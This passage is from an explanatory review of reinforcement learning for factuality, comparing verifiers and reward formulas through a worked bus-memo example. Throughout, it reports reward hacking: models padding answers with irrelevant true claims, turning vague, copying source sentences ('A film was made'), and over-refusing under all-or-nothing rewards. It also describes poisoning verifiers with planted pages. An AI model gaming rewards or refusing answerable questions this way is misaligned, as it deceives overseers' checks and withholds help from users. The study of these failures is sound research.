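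Contradicted claims were usually the hardest to judge. On the first training dataset, the trained Qwen model gave the right verdict with exactly the right evidence for 30% of supported claims but only 11% of contradicted ones. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to find evidence specifically against the claim, not just relevant evidence. They also found that larger untrained models were less likely to give the verdict that there wasn't enough information. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters often labelled claims as contradicted when information was lacking.

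OpenFC works on the open web and is closer to what an adviser's developer would need. At each step, the eight-billion-parameter model searches, opens a page or stops, with a limit of 30 searches and page visits. It has a fourth verdict, "conflicting", for claims that have credible evidence on both sides and nothing to resolve the conflict.

Wang and colleagues first trained their model on 4,361 successful attempts by a larger model to check claims, with GPT-5.1 correcting the larger model's reasoning and searches step by step. They then ran GRPO on 7,483 claims that their model still got wrong at least some of the time. The reward was mainly for the right verdict, with a small bonus for efficient searching. Attempts with three or fewer searches and visits couldn't earn the bonus, so it didn't reward stopping almost at once.

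In a separate test, plain GRPO improved accuracy on real-world claims from 66% to 72%, but a score that gives all four verdicts equal weight fell from 46% to 38%. The model seems to have improved on the common verdicts but got worse on the rare ones. The final version therefore gives training examples with unsettled claims 1.5 times the normal weight, and those with conflicting evidence 1.2 times.

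The table compares OpenFC's accuracy with that of GPT-5.4 using its own web search. GPT-5.4 is a much larger OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

| Test set | Did OpenFC train on similar claims? | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | Yes | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| SciFact (science) | Yes | 89.9% | 79.3% |
| QuanTemp++ (numbers and dates) | Yes | 86.9% | 65.2% |
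| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | No | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | No | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| HealthFC (health) | No | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| **Average** | | **70.4%** | **65.0%** |

OpenFC's lead comes from science and numerical claims like those it trained on. On the three unfamiliar sets, it averages 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averages 56.1%. It is still impressive that such a small model keeps up. Without this training, the same model with the same tools averages only 50.6% over all six sets. The training also taught it to search better. It uses about nine searches and page visits per claim, while a competitor with 30 billion parameters uses 17 and scores 60.5%.

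The health results are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a verifier as a reward. Medical experts had classed 423 of the 750 claims as unsettled, and OpenFC recognised only 40% of these. Only 36% of the claims it marked as contradicted actually were. An AI health adviser trained on these verdicts would often lose reward for unsettled claims as if they were false.

OpenFC recognised just 6% of the unsettled climate claims, although the labels may partly explain this. They were based on five Wikipedia passages per claim, and a web search may have found evidence that those passages lacked.

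### When sources disagree

FactReasoner handles conflicting evidence by calculating the probability that each claim is true. It starts each claim at 50% and each passage at a higher probability of being true, normally 99%. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim.

Suppose the article about City B's vote supports the claim with probability 0.8 and the fares page contradicts it with probability 0.9, the numbers used in the paper's worked example. The article makes the claim about four times as likely to be true as false (0.8 against 0.2), and the fares page makes it about nine times as likely to be false as true. Together they give odds of roughly 4 to 9 that the claim is true. After allowing for the small chance that a source is wrong, FactReasoner puts the claim's probability at 0.32 and counts it as unsupported.

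The next table shows how each scheme would treat the City B claim, depending on what the search finds. The probabilities come from FactReasoner's formula.

| Evidence found | Two verdicts | Three verdicts | Four verdicts | FactReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares page only | Not supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | 0.11 |
| Article only | Supported | Supported | Supported | 0.80 |
| Both | Depends on which source the model trusts | Depends on which source the model trusts | Conflicting, or contradicted if the model sees that the fares page is newer | 0.32 |
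| Neither | Not supported | Unsettled | Unsettled | 0.50 |

No scheme helps if the search finds only the article. The differences matter when it finds both sources or neither.

FactReasoner can also compare the sources with each other. In the paper's example, a third passage that contradicts the second raises the claim's probability from 0.32 to 0.59. But on the biographies, adding these comparisons barely changed the results because the passages mostly agreed, so the method remains largely untested on real disputes.

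FactReasoner's arithmetic also treats each passage as separate evidence, which is a problem when sources copy one another. If a second website rewrote the article about the vote, and the model scored it as equally strong evidence, the probability of the City B claim would rise to 0.64 and FactReasoner would count the claim as supported. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but it may miss a rewritten story. A human fact checker would try to trace both stories to the same council meeting.

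The same weakness lets people plant falsehoods. A bus company that wanted the mayor to drop the pilot could publish several pages announcing the end of City B's scheme. If these ranked highly in search results, training would reward advisers for repeating the claim, and the falsehood would reach users who never saw those pages. FactReasoner lets the developer give less reliable sources a lower prior, though somebody has to decide which sources those are. Lowering the article's prior from 99% to 50% reduces the claim's probability from 0.32 to 0.16.

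### Claims that change with time

"City B's buses are free" may be true this year and false next year, so the verifier needs the date of the answer. Stored search results make this harder because they can go out of date. Marinescu and colleagues stored theirs to give every method the same passages, which is sensible in an experiment. But a developer who did this to save money over a long training run could reward claims that are no longer true.

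OpenFC ignores pages published after the claim, and any page whose date it can't establish. In a benchmark, this prevents the verifier from reading later coverage that reveals the answer. The researchers block professional fact-checking sites such as Snopes for the same reason. But the date rule could do harm when training an adviser. Pages of current fares often have no publication date, so the verifier would discard the best evidence about City B and keep the dated article about the vote.

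### Who chooses the reference source?

Official statistics used to check political advice can be disputed, revised or published by someone with an interest in the result. The memo's figure of an 18% rise in ridership probably comes from the city, whose mayor favours the pilot. Because free buses sell no tickets, the city may have switched from counting tickets to using sensors or estimates, and part of the rise could come from the new method. A verifier that compared the memo with the city's report would still mark the figure as supported.

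The adviser could instead write "the city reports that ridership rose by 18%", which a verifier can support without settling the dispute. This is often the honest wording. But a model trained on such verdicts might learn to attribute every doubtful claim to somebody, because a verifier can easily confirm that a critic or minister said something.

Whoever runs the system can also change how it treats official evidence. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov. The chatbot used federal records to contradict several of President Trump's claims, including some about the 2020 election. The next day, it refused to answer some of the same questions. According to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), CNN's Daniel Dale said the administration appeared to have changed it.

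The cause is unclear. Lotz reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) that some colleagues at Axios still got answers while others got refusals, and that answers had returned by publication. Experts told Lotz that hidden instructions, chance, stored answers or differences between the two underlying models could explain this. Reports also differ on whether the chatbot still discussed inflation that day. Dale said it refused, but *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes it citing official price data.

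Users of America.gov could see the refusals and compare them. If a developer removed a source from a verifier's list, or told the verifier to treat election fraud as unsettled, the adviser would gradually learn different answers, and its users would have nothing to compare them with. Publishing the source list, the verifier's instructions and a sample of verdicts would let outsiders notice such a change and argue about whether the list was fair.

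## Turning the verdicts into one score for the answer

GRPO needs one score for each answer, so a developer has to combine the verdicts in a formula. The choice of formula matters because the model will learn whatever raises the score most easily. It might correct the false claim about City B, but it might also delete the claim, make it vaguer or surround it with safer facts.

### Ranking pairs of answers

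The first projects used factual precision only to decide which of two answers was better. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) called their version FactTune. They had a small language model write ten short biographies of each person, scored these with FActScore and paired them. Training a Llama 2 model on the pairs raised the number of correct facts per biography from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut the number of wrong ones from 5.2 to 2.0. On medical questions, wrong facts fell from 6.8 to 3.5 per answer.

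The researchers also paid people to check some answers from an older Llama model. On biographies, the human checkers found about the same improvement as FActScore. On medical questions, they found a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 27 by FActScore, so FActScore overstated the gain on the answers that most resemble advice.

A general assistant also has to write stories and give opinions, and training on facts alone can make it worse at following instructions. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore used two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by how well the answers followed instructions and the other by factual precision. The factual set covered only prompts that a model had classed as needing facts. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters beat the conventionally trained version only 41% of the time after training on the factual pairs alone.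 After training on both sets, it won 52% of the time and still made fewer errors than the conventional version.

Lin and colleagues also found that training a model on answers more accurate than its own can make it less accurate. A smaller Llama model scored 39% on biographies unaided and 55% when it could read retrieved passages. But when they trained it to prefer the answers written with passages over its own unaided ones, its unaided score fell to 24%. They suggest that it had learned to state things it didn't know. Later projects have mostly trained models on their own answers.

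Pairs prepared in advance also go out of date. As training changes the model, it starts to make mistakes that the pairs don't contain, which is one reason to check new answers during training instead.

### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave each new answer this reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × J

- F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of claims extracted. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero.
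- The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm (ln) gives diminishing returns. Going from 4 supported claims to 9 adds as much as going from 9 to 19.
- J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote for the same question, and 0 if it doesn't. This is the relevance point.
- λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

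Adding 1 to the denominator also affects whether an extra claim raises the first term. If the claim has probability p of being supported, the term becomes (F + p)/(T + 2) on average, which is an increase whenever p is greater than F/(T + 1). This threshold rises as the model improves. For the bus memo, with four of five claims supported, it is 67%. For a model that gets half its claims wrong, it is just under 50%, so guesses are worth including.

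The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. A larger model wrote 7,000 training questions that resembled real users' questions but called for factual answers. For each of 3,000 questions, the small model wrote ten answers with its reasoning, then learned to imitate the most precise one. It trained on the other 4,000 with GRPO, writing four answers per question. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the four answers' scores. Turtel and colleagues blamed that division for their forecaster's overconfidence.

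The verdicts came from the researchers' fast version of VeriScore, which needed 32 high-end H100 processors, as many as the training itself. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports that VeriScore uses about 33 searches per answer. At that rate, checking the roughly 16,000 answers in this training run would have taken about half a million searches.

The researchers tried several weights and tested each model on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

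| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
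| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Their main model was trained with the precision and relevance terms but not the detail term. It made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and more supported ones. The 54.4% win rate comes largely from biographies and one set of questions written by GPT-4, but on the two sets drawn from real users' requests, the win rates were 50.4% and 52.8%, close to a tie.

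DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. GRPO with precision alone as the reward had a somewhat higher win rate, 43.5%, and adding the relevance point raised it much more. This suggests that the choice of reward mattered more for helpfulness than checking new answers during training.

All these figures come from automatic judges, and the researchers didn't have people check the answers. The result may also be hard to repeat, since *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports precision gains of only 1.1 and 2.8 points from a rerun on a smaller budget.

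### Filler and vagueness

Of the six models in the table, the one trained on precision and detail has the best factual scores and the worst win rate. The researchers read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The lecture on immigration law in reply to a question about Leon Wildes is an extreme case.

The relevance point reduced the problem but did not remove it. With λ at 0.1, the model gave 44.2 supported claims per answer, almost twice as many as the original model. GPT-4o again preferred the original model's answers more than half the time.

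A model can also raise its score by being vague. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained a model on VeriScore and found that it tended to write broad, obviously true statements where a more useful answer would have given details. In the bus memo, "some cities have reconsidered free fares" would be much easier to support than a claim about City B, but the mayor would learn very little from it. A model that can read its sources while writing can also take the shortcut of copying sentences from them.

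### One mark for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a much simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts the evidence, and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

They took their questions from real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, they searched the web using an existing answer to each question and stored up to ten pages. During training, a program picked the eight stored passages most relevant to the new answer, and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters read the answer and the passages together. Because the model checked the answer in one reading instead of extracting claims and checking each separately, the system handled two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

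The stored pages are a weak point because they reflect the subjects of an earlier answer. A new claim on a different subject may pass because the pages contain no evidence about it. If the earlier answer about free buses never mentioned City B, the false claim would probably pass.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a model to judge general answer quality, and higher scores are better.

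| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| GRPO with a general quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| GRPO with the binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors slightly more than VeriScore did and lowered general quality far less. Rewarding general quality alone made the answers less accurate, which fits the earlier evidence about training on approval.

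Most of the improvement came from making fewer claims. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to say "I don't know", which earns the full reward because it counts as free of contradictions. On one set of short questions about obscure facts, it declined to answer 55% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

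An all-or-nothing reward could make an adviser too cautious. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims is then free of errors 60% of the time, and an answer with 30 claims only 21% of the time. Every extra claim that might be wrong lowers the expected score, and the reward gives no credit for adding a useful one.

The KL penalty discourages the model from shortening its answers by keeping it close to the longer ones it used to give. In one experiment, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 was too weak and led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.003 for the four-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the eight-billion-parameter model, so a developer would probably have to find the right strength by trial.

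Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, left out the KL penalty. Their reward also gave 1 or 0 for accuracy, but an answer earned 1 only if the evidence supported every claim extracted from it. The reward included a small penalty for thin answers. One version of their Qwen3-4B model went from 16.6 claims per biography to 5.2, while the share of correct claims rose from 29% to 52%. The trained models declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions.

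They tried two other ways to get fuller answers. The first gave a bonus when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't lengthen the answers, perhaps because the original's extra detail was so often wrong that the judge preferred the shorter version. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, which made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three test sets.

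### The bus memo under both rewards

The table below scores several versions of the memo. For the three-part reward, λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1. In these examples, the padded memos and the one-sentence memo lose the relevance point, and the others win it. The verifier makes no mistakes, and the stored pages include City B's current fares. As before, the survey of new riders is unpublished, so the verifier finds no evidence about it.

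| Version of the memo | F | T | Three-part reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4 | 5 | 0.783 | 0 |
| City B claim deleted | 4 | 4 | 0.916 | 1 |
| City B claim deleted, ten filler claims added | 14 | 14 | 0.960 | 1 |
| City B claim kept, ten filler claims added | 14 | 15 | 0.902 | 0 |
| City B claim replaced by an invention that no source covers | 4 | 5 | 0.783 | 1 |
| City B claim deleted, survey finding added | 4 | 5 | 0.783 | 1 |
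| Start date only | 1 | 1 | 0.507 | 1 |

The first score, for example, is 4/6 + 0.01 × ln 5 + 0.1 = 0.783. Deleting the false claim raises it by 0.133, so the three-part reward pushes the model in the right direction. But padding the corrected memo raises the score again, even though the memo loses the relevance point, and five filler claims would be enough for a net gain.

Padding the memo raises the score mainly through the first term, which goes from 4/5 to 14/15, a gain of 0.133. The detail term adds only 0.011, so the padded memo would still score higher with λ set to 0, by 0.933 to 0.900. The effect comes from the 1 in the denominator and fades as answers get longer. Going from 30 supported claims to 40, with no errors, adds only about 0.011 to the two terms combined, which is less than the answer would lose with the relevance point. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' models wrote around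 40 claims or more per answer, so their experiments may understate how much an adviser that writes short memos would gain from filler.

Padding can also hide an error. The memo that keeps the false claim and adds ten filler claims scores 0.902, almost as much as the memo that deletes the false claim. The binary reward's clearest advantage here is that it gives the padded memo 0.

But it also gives full marks to a memo containing only the start date. The two rewards handle unsettled claims in opposite ways, each accepting one side of the trade-off described earlier. The binary reward ignores these claims, so the invention is not penalized, while the three-part reward counts them as wrong, so the survey finding lowers the score as much as the false claim about City B.

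*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a reward that counts filler against the answer. It uses a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover. Precision is the share of the answer that is both correct and necessary, and the reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is low if either one is low. If the memo's four true facts were all necessary, adding ten filler claims would cut its precision from 100% to 29%. But somebody has to decide what is necessary, and if the list for the mayor's question left out who the new riders were, the survey finding might count as filler too.

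### Which difference mattered?

Unlike VeriScore, the binary reward has only two levels, scores the answer as a whole, and penalizes contradictions but not missing evidence. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three rewards that each kept some of these features.

| Reward | What it keeps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if VeriScore reaches 0.5, otherwise 0 | Two levels | The reward still depended on style, and general quality fell |
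| Share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict | Penalizes only contradictions | The model wrote true but less relevant statements |
| Rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10 | Judges the whole answer | The model learned the styles that the verifier favoured |

They conclude that the reward works because it combines a judgement of the whole answer with a yes-or-no score. That may be right, but the first of these tests is weak. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer can get full marks with half its claims unsupported, a much looser standard than requiring no errors.

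Wang, Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping claim extraction and testing an all-or-nothing score against a graded one, the share of claims that were supported. The two gave very similar results, with the graded score slightly ahead on the accuracy of individual claims. If having only two levels were what mattered, the all-or-nothing score should have done clearly better.

*Only Say What You Know* compares the three-part reward with the binary reward on five models. Its main score combines factual precision with a capped count of supported claims. The two rewards scored within 0.7 points of each other on every model. On Qwen3-8B, the three-part reward scored 65.2 and the binary reward 65.8, compared with 65.6 without either, so neither changed the score much. The score is a poor measure of filler, because a true but irrelevant claim can raise it.

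The missing relevance point may explain much of the gap on AlpacaEval. Chen, Asai and colleagues seem to have used the claim score alone as their VeriScore reward. In the earlier experiments on Llama, using the claim score alone also made answers less helpful, and adding the relevance point restored their helpfulness.

Chen, Asai and colleagues say they stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, so they used AlpacaEval both to help select the models and to evaluate them afterward. The VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so either the rule didn't apply to that run or the score dropped suddenly.

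So there isn't much evidence that dense rewards are harmful in themselves, but they give the model more ways to raise its score slightly without improving the answer. Each of these needs a countermeasure, such as a relevance check. A binary reward gives the model fewer such ways but can leave a weak model with nothing to learn from. Suppose a model writes answers with 30 claims, each with an 85% chance of being right. Fewer than 1% of its answers would be free of errors. In about 94% of groups of eight answers, all eight would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question under GRPO. Penalizing only the contradictions that the verifier finds makes the test easier to pass, partly because it misses some errors.

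A developer could start with a graded score and move to a stricter, two-level one once a reasonable share of answers pass. I am more worried about what both scores leave out, so the relevance check probably deserves more effort than the choice between them.

### Using what the model already knows

Some methods avoid searching during training by relying on the model's own knowledge. A simple one is to measure the model's confidence. In a second version of FactTune, Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. Llama 2's wrong facts per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.1, nearly as low as with the version that used Wikipedia, but its correct facts also fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.3. The danger is that a mistake the model makes consistently will get a high score.

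*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF) guards against this by checking the model's knowledge once, before training. The base model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia and makes a checklist of the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. The supported and contradicted claims are also used to train a small model that predicts whether a claim is true.

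During training, the reward has three main parts:

- the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly
- the share of checklist facts it gets right among those it mentions
- the average truth score of all its claims.

Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format, and discourage excessive length. The table shows the results of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with different balances between the main parts. LongFact and Factory are sets of factual questions, and the win rates are against the base model.

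| Reward | Precision on LongFact | Win rate on LongFact | Win rate on Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.5% | – | – |
| Checklist only | 67.2% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Half checklist, half truth score | 70.4% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truth score only | 79.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

The win rates are high partly because the opponent was a base model with no training as an assistant, but the differences between rewards are still informative. Rewarding only true claims made the answers more accurate and much less useful, while rewarding only coverage made them useful but slightly less accurate. A checklist seems a better way to encourage detail than counting supported claims, because true statements only count if they're on the list.

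Scoring an answer this way is also faster. It took 2.0 seconds, against 10.9 for a parallel version of VeriScore, and needed no searches. The preparation took 20 hours, but a developer can reuse the results in later training runs.

For the mayor's question, though, the checklist would be nearly empty. It can contain only facts that the base model already produces and Wikipedia supports, which rules out the pilot's cost, ridership and passenger survey. The researchers accept this limit because they aim to make a model express knowledge it already has. Advice about a local decision nearly always needs more than that, and for tasks that do, they suggest adding retrieval or human-written data.

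*Only Say What You Know* takes a different approach, which it calls calibration-aware generation. Here the verdicts become labels instead of a reward:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening anything that rests on unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
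4. The model learns by imitation to label its own reasoning and write the more cautious answer.

Smaller models then get further training, in which a larger model that has already learned the method guides their choice of words.

The model can still explore a doubtful idea in its reasoning, as long as it keeps the idea out of the answer. It might suppose that City B has ended its scheme, label that step unreliable and leave City B out of the memo. Because the model learns by imitating finished answers instead of searching for a high score, it probably has fewer chances to exploit the verifier.

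On Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60% to 71%, while the measure of how many supported claims the answers contained fell from 79% to 73%. After the further training, precision was 70% and the supported-claims measure was 77%. The combined score was 70.6, about five points higher than with either the three-part reward or the binary reward. The answers were 63% shorter but lost relatively few supported claims.

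The paper also gives a rule for choosing the threshold. If a true statement does an amount of good u₁ and a false one does an amount of harm u₂, the model should include a statement when its probability of being true is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If an error does as much harm as a true statement does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. In the experiments, thresholds of 40% to 50% gave the best benchmark scores, but they are too low for most advice because a step could count as reliable with only half its claims supported. Using one threshold for a whole memo also makes little sense, since an error of a day in the pilot's start date would hardly matter to the mayor, but an error of $2 million in its cost could change the decision.

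## Giving credit to individual sentences

After a formula combines the bus memo's five verdicts into one score, GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in the memo the same advantage, which is positive if the score is above the group's average and negative if it is below. If the memo's factual precision is 80% and its group averages 70%, training makes all its sentences more likely, including the false one about City B. If the group averages 90%, training makes them all less likely, including the correct one about the cost.

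Penalizing a whole answer for an error is wasteful because most of the answer is usually correct. In *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model answered financial questions from documents. On average, only 2.8% of an answer's tokens were wrong, but 95% of the groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an error.

### Attaching verdicts to sentences and claims

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid people to mark the errors in answers that a small model had written from supplied passages. They used the marks to train three reward models, which separately scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, the accuracy of each sentence, and the completeness of the whole answer. They then trained a language model on these scores. The accuracy model classified 81.6% of its sentences as accurate,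 compared with 78.1% after ordinary training on human preferences. Human checkers also found fewer factual errors.

Their experiments showed early signs of a copying problem. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers grew from 102 words to 179 and copied a lot of text from the passages. The accuracy model also tended to make its mistakes on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages.

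*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of where to apply the reward. The model in training extracts its own claims, checks them against Wikipedia and rates how informative they are. The researchers applied the reward from these checks and ratings at three levels. The table shows average factual precision on three sets of questions.

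| Where the reward applies | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Whole answer | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Each sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Each claim | 66.8% | 68.6% |

Finer rewards did better on both models, but the gains were small. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing the evidence source or the judge affected scores more than any method it tested. The Qwen model also answered fewer of the biography questions after training on claim-level rewards, down from 73% to 59%.

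*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to pairs of better and worse answers. This version of DPO ignores the false sentences in the better answer, which ordinary DPO would reinforce, and the true ones in the worse answer. On the main test set, a Llama model scored 49% before training, 68% after ordinary DPO and 78% after Mask-DPO. However, the program that produced these scores had also chosen the training pairs. When FActScore graded the same answers, Mask-DPO beat ordinary DPO by only two points. On biographies, wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

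### Earning the reward by copying

Advisers often write from documents that a search tool found, and the verifier may check their answers against the same documents. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn in this situation when the reward is the share of sentences that the documents support.

A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. The verifier nearly always accepts such sentences. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the verifier rejected 4.2% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B had copied and 15.3% of its other sentences. In another set of answers, human labellers found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others.

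The reward for an answer is therefore

reward = a + ρ × (c − a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, c is the share of copied sentences that the verifier supports, and a is the share of the model's own sentences that it supports. With the ASQA figures, c − a is about 0.11, so copying one more sentence in an answer of four raises the reward by nearly 0.03 on average. The model's own sentences don't need to become any more reliable.

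The next table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and testing it on ASQA. A sentence is empty if the verifier would accept it given only the question. For example, "The song was released" is empty in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the model's reply.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
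|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO achieved an almost perfect reward, but its answers were much worse. After training, 81% of them contained no sentence that the model had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8% in an even simpler way. Its most common sentences became "A film was made" and "A song was released", and its exact match score was 0.5.

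The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty subtracted just enough that copying brought no more reward than writing. The model then declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. Across all tests of the copy penalty, 47% of refusals were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

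Pham and colleagues argue that no strength of KL penalty would solve the problem, because a stronger penalty shrinks the useful gains along with the shortcuts. Their argument follows from the formula for the ideal trade-off between reward and penalty, but they trained only without the penalty and at one standard strength. An intermediate strength might be good enough in practice.

GRPO's single advantage makes the problem worse. The researchers took answers from four untrained models and worked out which sentences GRPO would reinforce. Leaving aside sentences whose answers scored exactly the group average, it would reinforce:

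- 76% of the supported, informative sentences that the models had written themselves
- 72% of the copied sentences
- 59% of the empty sentences
- 21% of the unsupported sentences.

So it does tend to discourage unsupported sentences, but it barely distinguishes between copying a source and using it well.

### Authored-sentence credit

The remedy in *Copying Is Not Grounding* is authored-sentence credit. It changes what earns the reward and which words receive it:

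1. **Check for copying.** A copied sentence gets a credit of 0, however accurate it is.
2. **Check for emptiness.** The verifier sees the sentence with only the question. If it accepts the sentence, the credit is 0.
3. **Check for support.** The verifier compares each remaining sentence with the passages and gives a probability, p, that they support it. The credit is 0 if p is 0.5 or less, and 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 if it is higher. A probability of 0.75 earns a credit of 0.58, and a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85.
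4. **Compare sentences.** The program pools the sentences from all eight answers to the question. It subtracts the average credit from each sentence's credit and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the credits are.
5. **Update the model.** Each token gets the advantage of its own sentence. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

Suppose the adviser writes two short answers to the mayor using the city's reports and City B's fares page. The verifier assigns full confidence to every sentence it marks as supported.

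| Answer | Sentence | Credit | Advantage with sentence credit | Advantage with ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First-year cost, in the model's own words | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| First | Start date, copied from a report | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Second | 18% rise in ridership, in the model's own words | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Second | City B ended its scheme | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The credits of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so they become advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Ordinary GRPO scores the first answer 100% and the second 50%. It therefore reinforces the copied date in the first answer and discourages the correct sentence about ridership in the second because of the error next to it.

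Sentence credit also removes one reason to write less. Under ordinary GRPO, deleting the sentence about City B would raise the second answer's score, and so raise the advantage given to the sentence about ridership. With sentence credit, the ridership sentence gets its advantage whether or not the sentence about City B is wrong.

### Results in 20 settings

The researchers trained four models, each with three to nine billion parameters, on 3,689 questions. They tested each model on five sets of questions, including three not used in training, for 20 settings in all. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported the sentences the models had written themselves.

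The error rate in these sentences fell in every setting, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals also fell. Shortcuts appeared in 55 of the 60 results from the three other methods (GRPO with a KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a sentence-level reward without the tests for copying and empty sentences). The researchers counted a result as a shortcut if copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if answers became over 15% shorter.

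ExpertQA, whose questions come from experts in various fields, is the closest of the five sets to advice. The researchers added it after training had finished, so they couldn't have tuned the method to it. The table shows each model before and after training with sentence credit.

| Model | Errors in its own sentences | Supported sentences of its own per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.2% → 3.7% | 2.3 → 3.4 | 7.3% → 0.1% |
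| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.7% → 7.7% | 2.1 → 3.2 | 7.7% → 1.0% |
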